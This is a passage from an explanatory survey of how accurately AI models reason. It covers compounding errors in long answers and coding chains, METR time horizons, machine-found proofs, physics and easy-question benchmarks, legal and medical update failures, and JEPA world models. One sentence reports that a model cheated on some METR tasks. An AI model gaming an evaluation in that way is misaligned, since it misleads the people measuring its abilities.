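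Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found a similar effect in July 2026 when models wrote long factual answers from memory. The study tested 11 open-weight models with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama 3 families, with reasoning switched off. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. These are the results for four Qwen3 models on one set of open-ended questions, with the last column calculated from the other two:

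| Parameters | Unsupported claims at the start | Relative increase by the end | Unsupported claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63% | 14% | about 72% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 49% | about 57% |
| 8 billion | 21% | 97% | about 42% |
| 32 billion | 11% | 153% | about 28% |

The last column shows that the largest model was still the most accurate at the end of its answers, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable. The largest model's accuracy did fall more, by about 17 percentage points compared with 9 for the smallest.

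The paper's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in deterioration with model size, comes from biographies. The share of unsupported claims rose by 6% in relative terms for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 230% for the 32-billion one. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its share could not have risen by more than 11%. The odds, meaning the ratio of unsupported to supported claims, have no such ceiling. They roughly doubled for the smaller model and rose about fivefold for the larger, so by this measure the larger model still deteriorated faster, but only by a factor of a little over two.

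False claims also tended to follow other false claims. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one (about 80% against 74%). In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely (about 50% against 29%), though the larger model's error rate was lower in both cases.

To explain the runs, Chakrabarti compares each model with a stronger one, called the oracle. For a possible next token x, their disagreement is:

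δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

Here p_M is the model's probability for the token and p_O is the oracle's. The average squared disagreement over the tokens the model might choose splits into two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

E[δ] is the model's average disagreement with the oracle. Chakrabarti calls its square "bias²" and calls the variance, which is how much the disagreement differs from one possible token to another, "risk". Suppose a model gives the years 1987 and 1988 a probability of 50% each, while the oracle gives 1987 90% and 1988 10%. Then δ is −0.59 for 1987 and 1.61 for 1988. Bias² is 0.26 and risk is 1.21, so risk makes up most of the average squared disagreement. If the model picks 1988, it must continue from a year that is probably wrong.

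Risk made up 31% of the squared disagreement in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 14-billion-parameter one. After a false claim began, the model's uncertainty halved within one token, while its disagreement with the oracle took three to five tokens to halve. A detector that compares the meanings of repeated answers also gave weaker warnings for later false claims in a run than for the first one.

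Chakrabarti then tested whether risk causes the later errors. Whenever the disagreement crossed a threshold, the software reduced the probability of tokens with unusually high or low δ without changing the average disagreement. In six models from the three families, this cut the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by between 35% and 74%.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of tokens contributes to these runs of errors, but its method isn't a practical remedy because it needs a stronger model running alongside the first. The experiment also doesn't cover reasoning or code, and Sinha's results suggest that reasoning could make a large difference.

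### Twenty coding requests in a row

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) is the most direct test of whether errors compound in recent agents. It uses 280 chains of 20 programming requests, taken from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. An agent worked on each request in a fresh conversation, starting from the code left by the previous requests. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent never saw the results.

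On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests when given one at a time. The formula predicts that they would complete 20 in a row 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). In 39% of attempts, the agent completed every request when it was given and never broke an earlier feature. The formula was close partly because it assumes that agents never repair their errors, and they eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. Still, with those repairs, 51% of attempts ended with code that passed all the tests.

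Failures were not independent, however. This table shows the share of requests that three of the agents completed, depending on how many earlier requests were still failing:

| | None | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% | 94% | 92% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 78% | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 87% | 80% | 79% |

This pattern arises partly because the requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. But when agents attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code, they failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often than on the faulty code. Unlike the models in Sinha's experiment, the agents started each conversation without a record of their earlier mistakes, which remained only in the code. When the earlier code had passed the hidden tests, agents built on their own work almost as well as on human work.

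Asking another model to check the code helped little. The ten reviewers judged whether an implementation was correct with 53% accuracy, barely better than a coin flip. Seven of them accepted at least 77% of the wrong implementations, and the other three rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones.

Voting among different models would also work less well, because they tended to fail on the same chains. On the first attempt, all ten agents completed the same 16% of the chains, and none completed another 16%. If their failures had been independent, fewer than one chain, on average, would have fallen into either group.

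An outside check worked better. Average completion rose from 51% to 59% when an agent was told after each failure only that verification had failed, and had one chance to repair the code. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. After a successful repair, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the agent had never made the mistake.

The benchmark covers only Python, many of its projects are small, and the 20 requests do not all depend on one another. Because its tests are hidden, agents also lack information that a working programmer would often have. Still, errors added up for the agents it tested, which included some of the strongest available in the autumn of 2026.

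### Why agents can still complete longer tasks

Even so, the length of the tasks that agents can complete has grown quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), which introduced the measure, observed that agents had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual steps.

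METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours by March 2026. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few very long tasks.

Later models are even harder to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks in June, so its estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust.

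The trend is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a blog post from November 2026 (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published the same month, used longer and more open-ended tasks.

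This growth is consistent with the compounding formula if the error rate falls with each generation of models. If each model made errors at a constant rate per hour of human work, the rise from GPT-5's horizon to Opus 4.6's would mean that the rate fell to about a fifth in roughly half a year. There is no reason in LeCun's argument why this growth should stop at any particular task length.

Failures don't come at a constant rate, though. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. With a constant error rate, six successes would occur on no more than about one task in 16, and so would six failures. GPT-5's failures depended largely on which task it was doing, so the length of a task is only a rough guide to its difficulty.

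*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were about as hard for the AI systems as tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily for longer ones. Advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks is therefore a much bigger achievement than advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones, although both are tenfold increases.

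Differences in the tests explain much of the apparent conflict between METR's results and the studies of snowballing errors. Chakrabarti's models wrote from memory, without reasoning or tools, and could not take back a false claim. METR's agents can run code and see the result, and METR chooses tasks with clear success criteria that software can check. Such tasks give an agent more chances to notice a mistake, though Cuadron and Gupta's results show that agents still miss many.

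A 50% success rate is also a low standard. If errors came at a constant rate, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

Figures from inside companies suggest that AI agents do much worse on everyday work than METR's trend implies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published on November 18, gives data on the company's own agents. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) extended METR's trend to September 2026 and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the estimate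 of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data. The size of the gap is uncertain because the 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation from a different capability index, not a METR measurement.

LeCun's formula therefore reasonably describes an agent that works without outside checks, but it doesn't set a permanent limit on how long a task an agent can complete. Better models lower the error rate, and a good check can stop an error from spreading. Long tasks without such a check are the hardest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update included some of these. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

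## How accurately current models reason, on hard problems and easy ones

Whether a model gets a task right depends on more than the task's length. In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved theorems that mathematicians had been attempting for decades, yet the best models still sometimes miscounted the mugs in a picture. Sceptics who say that current methods do not produce accurate reasoning have to explain the proofs, and anyone who disagrees with them has to explain the counting errors.

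### A proof about focusing waves

A circular ripple that travels inwards rises to a sharp peak at the centre and then spreads out again. In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing is always brief, so a wave is much milder at a typical moment than at its worst. 杨 (2026) explains this idea, the local smoothing conjecture, for general readers in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*.

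To state it precisely, mathematicians measure how peaked a wave u is with the L^p norm:

‖u‖_p = (∫ |u(x)|^p dx)^(1/p)

A larger p gives more weight to tall peaks. If the starting wave contains fine ripples, focusing can make this norm much larger later on. Limiting the norm requires a smoother starting wave, with the extra smoothness measured in derivatives, which can be fractional. In n dimensions, a limit that holds at every moment requires (n − 1)(1/2 − 1/p) derivatives. Wang (2026), in *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*, gives Sogge's prediction that averaging over time should reduce this requirement by almost 1/p of a derivative whenever p is at least 2n/(n − 1). In two dimensions this threshold is 4. At p = 4, a limit at every moment requires a quarter of a derivative, and averaging should remove nearly all of that requirement.

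*The Work of Hong Wang* (2026) explains that local smoothing implies several other central conjectures. It implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which implies the restriction conjecture, which implies the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment pointing in every direction. Progress on local smoothing had been slow, and an early method of Thomas Wolff's achieved the predicted saving in two dimensions only for p above 74. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang completed the two-dimensional case of local smoothing in 2019, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

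OpenAI's models produced a proof for every dimension on October 18, 2026. *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现* (张, 2026) reports that the proof uses a new auxiliary partial differential equation and that a day later the company had a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Wang writes that the argument depends on one estimate. The company published both versions on October 26. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* called the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data", which experts would still have to turn into understanding.

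In November, a proof found with AI also settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how primes are distributed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites Levent Alpöge's Lean version of the more general form of the hypothesis.

Copying can't explain these results, because no proof of either conjecture existed. A loose grasp of the subject can't explain them either, because one false step ruins a proof. But in mathematics, unlike in most subjects, definitions and axioms determine what is true, so a model that has the problem statement has all the facts it needs.

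### What the proof checker contributes

A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps small enough for a program to check. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the proof writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, cites the rule that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and concludes that the sum is twice a whole number. If a step cites a rule that does not apply, the program rejects the proof. Scientific American, reporting on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct.

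Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the conjecture it was translated from. The program checks only that the steps prove the formal statement, so people have to check the match themselves, which is usually much less work than reading the proof.

Translating a proof into Lean used to be slow work for experts. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how that changed during 2026. In May a Meta paper claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors. In early September Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, writing about 13 million lines of code. By November the same job took 30 hours. Formalisation also exposes human mistakes. When Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it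 found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

The published theorems show what the model and the checker can do together, but because the program discards failed attempts, they do not show how often the model's first attempt is right. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, for instance, ChatGPT settled only about a tenth of the open conjectures it had rated as promising.

OpenAI has less confidence in proofs that Lean has not checked. On October 6 it released hundreds of results, about a third of them with formal proofs, according to Quanta Magazine. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some of the results without formal proofs "could have issues".

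### Fifty physics calculations

A test without a proof checker better measures the accuracy of a model's own reasoning. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists in areas such as quantum field theory, fluid flow and cosmology. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less.

Many contributors altered a calculation from one of their recent papers so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. The solver has to find the original paper, adapt its equations, and solve them numerically, taking care at the endpoints, where the equations become singular. Suvrat Raju, who helped write the original paper, needed about a day. The team asked for numerical answers because physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent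 ways, and a language model comparing the versions might make mistakes. The team also supplied values for both relevant and irrelevant quantities.

The agents could write and run programs, but they had no answer key. Each attempted the whole set once with web search and once without:

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
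| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost less than $3 per problem. The team at first thought several more of its answers were wrong, but these proved right once the experts rechecked their own solutions and corrected subtle errors in them.

GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either. Without web search, the model failed on three more problems, and for two of them it answered incorrectly that the problem was impossible.

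The score is imprecise, because a model that failed on 5% of such problems would still do this well on a set of 50 more than a quarter of the time. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that answers leaked. Still, the result is strong evidence that a current model can carry out a long calculation accurately without anyone checking its steps.

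Some of the other agents' mistakes came from using published material that didn't match the question. Gemini and GLM applied the published five-dimensional formulas to the four-dimensional black hole problem. Opus 5.5 solved one problem correctly without web search, but with search it found a related paper and used that paper's starting data instead of the data in the question. Earlier models made the same kind of mistake when they gave the standard Monty Hall answer to a version with glass doors.

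A physicist also reaches a calculation with a definite answer only late in the work, after choosing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning the question into something calculable. Chandra and colleagues found that agents were poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original was too hard, and said that autonomous agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. On October 26 OpenAI did announce a rigorous mathematical construction of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds quarks together, but that problem is also stated exactly.

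### Easy questions, asked more than once

In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tested models on questions that most people would find easy. Their test, *Humanity's First Exam*, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. One prompt shows some coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Others involve simple arithmetic or instructions that forbid the most natural answer.

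The benchmark separates what a model can do from what it does dependably:

- **pass@1** is the share of prompts that a model gets right on a single try.
- **pass@k** counts a task as solved if at least one of k tries is right.
- **pass^k** counts it as solved only if all k tries are right.

The family versions of the last two scores look across the related questions as well as across repeated tries. If the tries are independent and each has a probability q of being right, then:

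pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

pass^k = q^k

If a model's chance of success on each try is q = 0.97, it would almost certainly succeed at least once in four tries, but it would succeed on all four only about 89% of the time.

The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on one try and scored 100% on the family version of "at least once". They averaged 85.8% on the family version of "every time", and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the two family scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

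On a single try, the best models got between 2% and 4% of the easy questions wrong. Much of the drop to a score of 85.8% comes from requiring several right answers in a row. The stricter score is still the relevant one for a business that wants to run the same simple task thousands of times without supervision. As with the steps of a long task, majority voting would help only with errors that vary from one try to the next.

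Even 2% to 4% is not an everyday error rate, because the team kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four tries. A failure also had to be one that would strike people as absurd. However, one of the five models was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small one, so the strongest models may have passed some of the prompts every time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That figure depends partly on how many of the prompts include an image, so it is not an error rate for images. But Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A likely explanation is that when a model misreads a picture, it then reasons from the misreading.

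### Keeping a described world consistent

Other tests describe a situation in words and check whether a model's answers stay consistent with it. In *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a story arrives in rounds, and the model has to record each event as a change to a simulated world. Suppose a courier carries a card to a gate and a guard then opens the gate with it. The courier must have handed over the card, even if the story doesn't mention it, so the model has to record the handover before the opening. A model that only marks the gate as open has the right final state but the wrong sequence of events.

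The 31 stories come at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, the world already contains the object types, objects and actions that the story needs. At the middle level, the model has to define the actions itself, and at the hardest, it starts with only a map. Chen and colleagues separately score the share of requirements that a model completes and the share of causal and timing relations that it gets right.

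All eight models did worse as the ready-made structure disappeared. Completion fell from 94% in the first round of the easiest level to 77% in the last round of the hardest for Qwen 3.8 Max, the best of them, and from 91% to 59% for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash. Part of this fall is due to the extra work. The causal relations are a fairer comparison because they stay the same at every level, and the average share that models got right still fell from 68% to 36%. But a model that never built the card reader could not use it in the right order, so some causal failures may be building failures. The scores may also contain errors because a language model judged whether each event had taken place.

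In a second part of the benchmark, models predict how a world will change, and software calculates the true outcome. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted changes that are right with the share of real changes that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when they had the rules in detail but saw no intermediate results, and between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had only general descriptions.

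Chen and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the models depend on written rules and have not mastered how the world works. That seems too harsh, because the general descriptions omit details that determine the numbers, and a person could not have worked them out either. The models could often still tell which rules would apply. The decline over time is better evidence of a weakness. Even with detailed rules, the average score fell from 0.68 for the first stretch of a simulation to 0.44 for the last. When models saw the true state after each step, their scores hardly fell, even without the detailed rules. They could follow a changing world with regular correction, but their predictions became less accurate without it.

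Most of the eight models were small or inexpensive, and none was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the results can't show how well GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would do.

### The right law for the date

Courts usually apply the law that was in force when the relevant events took place, so a Chinese court deciding a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 may have to apply statutes that the Civil Code replaced in 2021. In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out from the facts of a case which law applies.

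Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half of which applied the old statutes and half the new Code. The models read the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and had to name the provisions that governed the case. To score the models, the researchers divided the number of provisions for which the model chose both the right article and the right version by the total number that either the model or the court chose.

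On samples of these cases, all nine models scored above 70% when the new law applied and below 25% when the old law did. Most errors came from using the Civil Code where an earlier statute applied.

The models seemed to have the knowledge they needed. When shown a provision and asked which of two laws it came from, they were right 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also correctly answered more than 80% of the questions about when each law applies. More reasoning did not reliably help. Qwen3-30B scored 29% on old-law cases without reasoning and 2% with it.

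What did help many models was a general reminder to consider when the events happened and whether a law applies retroactively. It didn't mention the case or give a rule for choosing. These are the scores on old-law cases, all with reasoning:

| | No reminder | General reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all effort levels | 13–15% | 47–50% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 24% | 42% |
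| Qwen3-80B | 3% | 39% |

The reminder also changed which models did well. With it, models that scored higher on general reasoning tests tended to do better on old-law cases, whereas without it those scores barely predicted performance. The stronger reasoners evidently had some of the necessary ability but did not use it unless the prompt raised the issue. Even with the reminder, models still lost at least half of the possible score, and Claude Opus 4.6 improved little.

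In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, models made the opposite mistake and followed outdated documents after the rules had changed. A simple preference for new or old rules can't explain both results. In each case, the models used the most readily available rule without working out which one applied on the relevant date.

### Revised medical advice

The date is not always the difficulty. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old medical recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The 1,709 changes included new doses, different thresholds for treatment, and wider or narrower groups of eligible patients. An evaluating model then judged whether each reply recognised the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included everything in the new recommendation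 that mattered:

| | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise the gap between the first and last columns, which was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some gap is almost inevitable, because noticing that advice has changed is easier than reproducing every condition in it, and a reply could miss the strictest standard through a minor omission. The middle column is therefore more useful to a doctor. By that measure, the strongest model still gave clinically incorrect advice about one time in twelve, even though it had been given the new guidance.

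Omissions can still be serious. Two clinicians reviewed 300 replies from a sample that deliberately included many failures, and judged 61 of the 144 incomplete replies to be clinically incorrect. For example, a reply that omits which patients qualify for a treatment could lead to the wrong people being treated.

When new advice replaced old advice outright, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the replacements but fully included only 41.1% in its answers. Telling it to prioritise the revised evidence made it less likely to repeat outdated advice and slightly more often correct, but did not significantly increase how often it included the whole change. This instruction was less effective than the reminder that helped many models choose the right law.

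### Difficulty, checking, perception or familiarity

These tests can be compared only roughly, because they used different models. The proofs came from some of the strongest systems, while the law study used models from early 2026 and World Agent used mostly cheap ones. Newer models may already do better on the latter two, as they did on most of the older failures that Queen and Zou retested. The easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are the exception, because the best models of November 2026 made mistakes on them.

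How hard a problem is for people clearly doesn't alone determine whether a model can solve it, because a model that can do research calculations can still fail at counting mugs. Difficulty still matters within a subject. The weaker agents failed on about half of the physics problems, and they would presumably have failed less often on undergraduate exercises.

Whether the work can be checked explains more, and the checks can come while a model is solving a problem or during its training. Lean rejects wrong steps while a system is still searching for a proof, which clearly helps. The physics agents could only test parts of a calculation by running programs, yet GPT-6 Astra was almost always right. Developers can also use automatic checks as rewards in training, which may be why models are so good at mathematics and programming. But a program could also grade answers about the number of mugs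 or the next state of a simulated world, so automatic grading doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly. Developers may just have trained models more on mathematics.

Models look less capable on work that only an expert can judge. Chandra and colleagues observed that agents asked to propose new physics problems focused too much on details that a person might find uninteresting. This was an impression from their experience and conversations, and they could not quantify it.

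Perception accounts for most of the failures on the easy questions, but it can't be the whole explanation. Models also made serious errors on the legal cases, the medical guidelines and the simulated worlds, which were all text.

Familiarity fits the text failures best, if it means the pull of a well-known answer rather than how new a problem is. OpenAI's models found the proof of local smoothing even though it was new. The text failures come when a prompt resembles a familiar case but differs in one important respect. Opus 5.5 took its data from a published paper, the legal models used the current Code, and some medical replies kept parts of the old advice. Familiarity fits World Agent less well, because its models had trouble tracking a sequence of events even when no familiar answer competed with the right one.

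Models can also overcome the tendency to give a familiar answer. Many of the physics problems were altered versions of published calculations, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. The physics problems stated the altered conditions, whereas a legal case gives dates without indicating that they determine which law applies. A lawyer would know to check the dates, and reminding Gemini 3.1 Pro to do so more than tripled its score.

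## Whether a different kind of system is needed

The models in the Chinese law study could usually tell the statutes apart but still applied the wrong one. Developers can train a language model to avoid this kind of failure once they know about it, but critics want a design in which such failures are less likely to arise. LeCun would have systems predict how the world changes instead of predicting text. Marcus would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Other researchers would keep the language model and add a separate world model. To support the case against current methods, these designs would have to make fewer confident errors than language models do, or reason more accurately, but researchers have so far mostly tested them on other things.

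### Predicting a summary of the next moment

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, as Dina reported. Investors have funded LeCun to test this idea. According to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), his startup, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March, when it was less than three months old.

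AMI Labs accepts that training networks to generate what comes next has worked extremely well for language. But it argues that the approach is poorly suited to data from cameras and other sensors, because much of that data is unpredictable. In a video of a street, for example, nobody could predict how every leaf will move, and a driver doesn't need to. A network that generates the next frame still has to choose a value for every pixel.

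LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a summary of the next image instead of the image itself. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version. An encoder turns each camera image into an embedding, which is a list of 192 numbers. A predictor takes the current embedding and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and estimates the next embedding. Training reduces this loss:

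L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λR(Z)

Here ẑ_{t+1} is the predicted embedding and z_{t+1} is the encoder's embedding of the actual next image. The first term is the squared distance between them. Because the encoder learns along with the predictor, it can reduce this distance by leaving out unpredictable details, such as the leaves. It could also make the distance zero by giving every image the same embedding, which would make the embeddings useless. R(Z) prevents this by penalising a set of embeddings Z whose distribution is not a bell curve in every direction, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

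To plan, the system needs an image of the goal. A search program generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor estimates the embedding that each would lead to. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, tries variations on them and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again. Replanning limits the build-up of prediction errors, which Maes and colleagues acknowledge as a problem for longer plans.

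Working with embeddings saves a lot of computation. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that an earlier JEPA system took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a system that generated pixels. Maes and colleagues' model has only 15 million parameters and makes a complete plan in under a second. Its success rate at pushing a T-shaped block into position was 18% higher than the most similar earlier model's. On the simplest task, moving between two rooms, it did worse than both JEPA models they compared it with.

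### Results from AMI Labs

Maes and colleagues' model could plan only over short periods. In *H-JEPA* (October 2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues tried to fix this by stacking several JEPAs. All five authors, including LeCun, list AMI as an affiliation. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) notes that most earlier research by team members still had ties to previous employers such as Meta.

Each level predicts twice as far ahead as the level below it and has its own embeddings. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. The bottom level's embeddings recorded the position of the robot's legs, which changes quickly. The top level's embeddings mostly lost that detail but kept the robot's location and the maze's layout. The top level planned a route, and the levels below planned how to reach the first point on that route.

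The robot reached its goal in 18% of attempts with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. A three-level version that used the same kind of embedding at every level succeeded only about half as often as the full system. Splitting up the route and planning it in more abstract terms therefore both helped.

The gains did not appear everywhere. Three levels did badly at pushing the T-shaped block, probably because the short recordings left the model with only 58% of the usual training data. The simulated tests also used a fixed camera and background. Zhang and colleagues did train the system on varied videos of real robots, but they evaluated its plans offline, without running them on a robot.

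*RoboJEPA* (2026) trained world models on recordings of many kinds of real robots. It found that prediction error varies predictably with model size and the amount of data, and that the pattern carries over to planning. French Tech Journal reports that the largest predictors had 8 billion parameters. LeCun's company is also trying to improve its models by making them bigger, so his disagreement with the makers of language models is about what a network should learn to predict.

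These results provide little evidence about chatbot hallucination, because none of the systems makes statements or answers questions. They are better evidence about internal world models. The simulated robot's embeddings contain its location, and the planner uses them to steer. But Othello-GPT also learned to track its board, and to use that information, by predicting tokens.

It is also unclear how a JEPA would recognise that it lacks knowledge. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and the embedding records its position as −1 or +1. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0, where the ball will never be. The encoder can avoid the error by leaving out the ball's position, but then the planner can't take the ball into account. Either way, the output doesn't show that there were two possibilities. A version that predicts probabilities could show this, but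 according to *From Generation to Simulation*, researchers have studied it only in theory and in toy experiments.

Maes and colleagues measured their model's "surprise", the gap between its predictions and what then happened. Surprise rose sharply when an object jumped to a new place, and much less when an object changed colour. This warning is useful for a robot, but it comes only after the prediction has failed, and a person asking a question needs it before acting on the answer.

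Not everyone expects world models of this kind to lead to general intelligence. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) reports that Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that existing AI systems lack. She adds that nobody yet knows what such a model should represent, or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce flexible intelligence. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* estimates a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028, and gives March 2028 as the median date for AMI's first public release. These are one forecaster's estimates, but they suggest the work is at an early stage.

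### Explicit symbols and rules

Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with symbols that a program can store, look up and manipulate by fixed rules. A neurosymbolic chess player could store the position as a list of pieces and their squares, use a program to work out the legal moves, and let a network choose among them. It would never make an illegal move, even if the network chose bad ones.

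The same design could prevent some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers from a database or abstains. It does not have to estimate its confidence, because a program can check whether a database field is empty.

AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, shows how a language model and a rule-based program can work together. To prove that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles, the language model might suggest marking the midpoint of the third side. The program then derives everything that follows from the new point, including that the two halves of the triangle are congruent, which proves the result. If the program can't finish the proof, the language model suggests something else. A bad suggestion could waste time but could not produce a false proof. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Since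 then, language models working with the proof checker Lean have proved results far beyond geometry.

Outside mathematics, somebody or something has to turn a messy situation into symbols. In the benchmark of easy questions, a program could count the mugs without steam if it had a correct list of which mugs were steaming. But most of the models' errors on that benchmark were errors of perception, so the list would often be wrong. Rules would probably help more with the Chinese court cases, because a program could always compare the date of each event with the date the Civil Code came into force. Lawyers would still have to write rules for the exceptions, and the network would have to extract the right dates from the facts.

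Robotics systems can also combine symbols with learned prediction. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) considers both learned and symbolic abstractions for planning long tasks. Its learned part uses the same training objective as Maes and colleagues.

### A language model with a separate world model

A less drastic proposal keeps the language model for writing and moves knowledge of the subject into another component. In January 2026, Niimi built a small system of this kind to write smartphone reviews (*The Mouth Is Not the Brain*).

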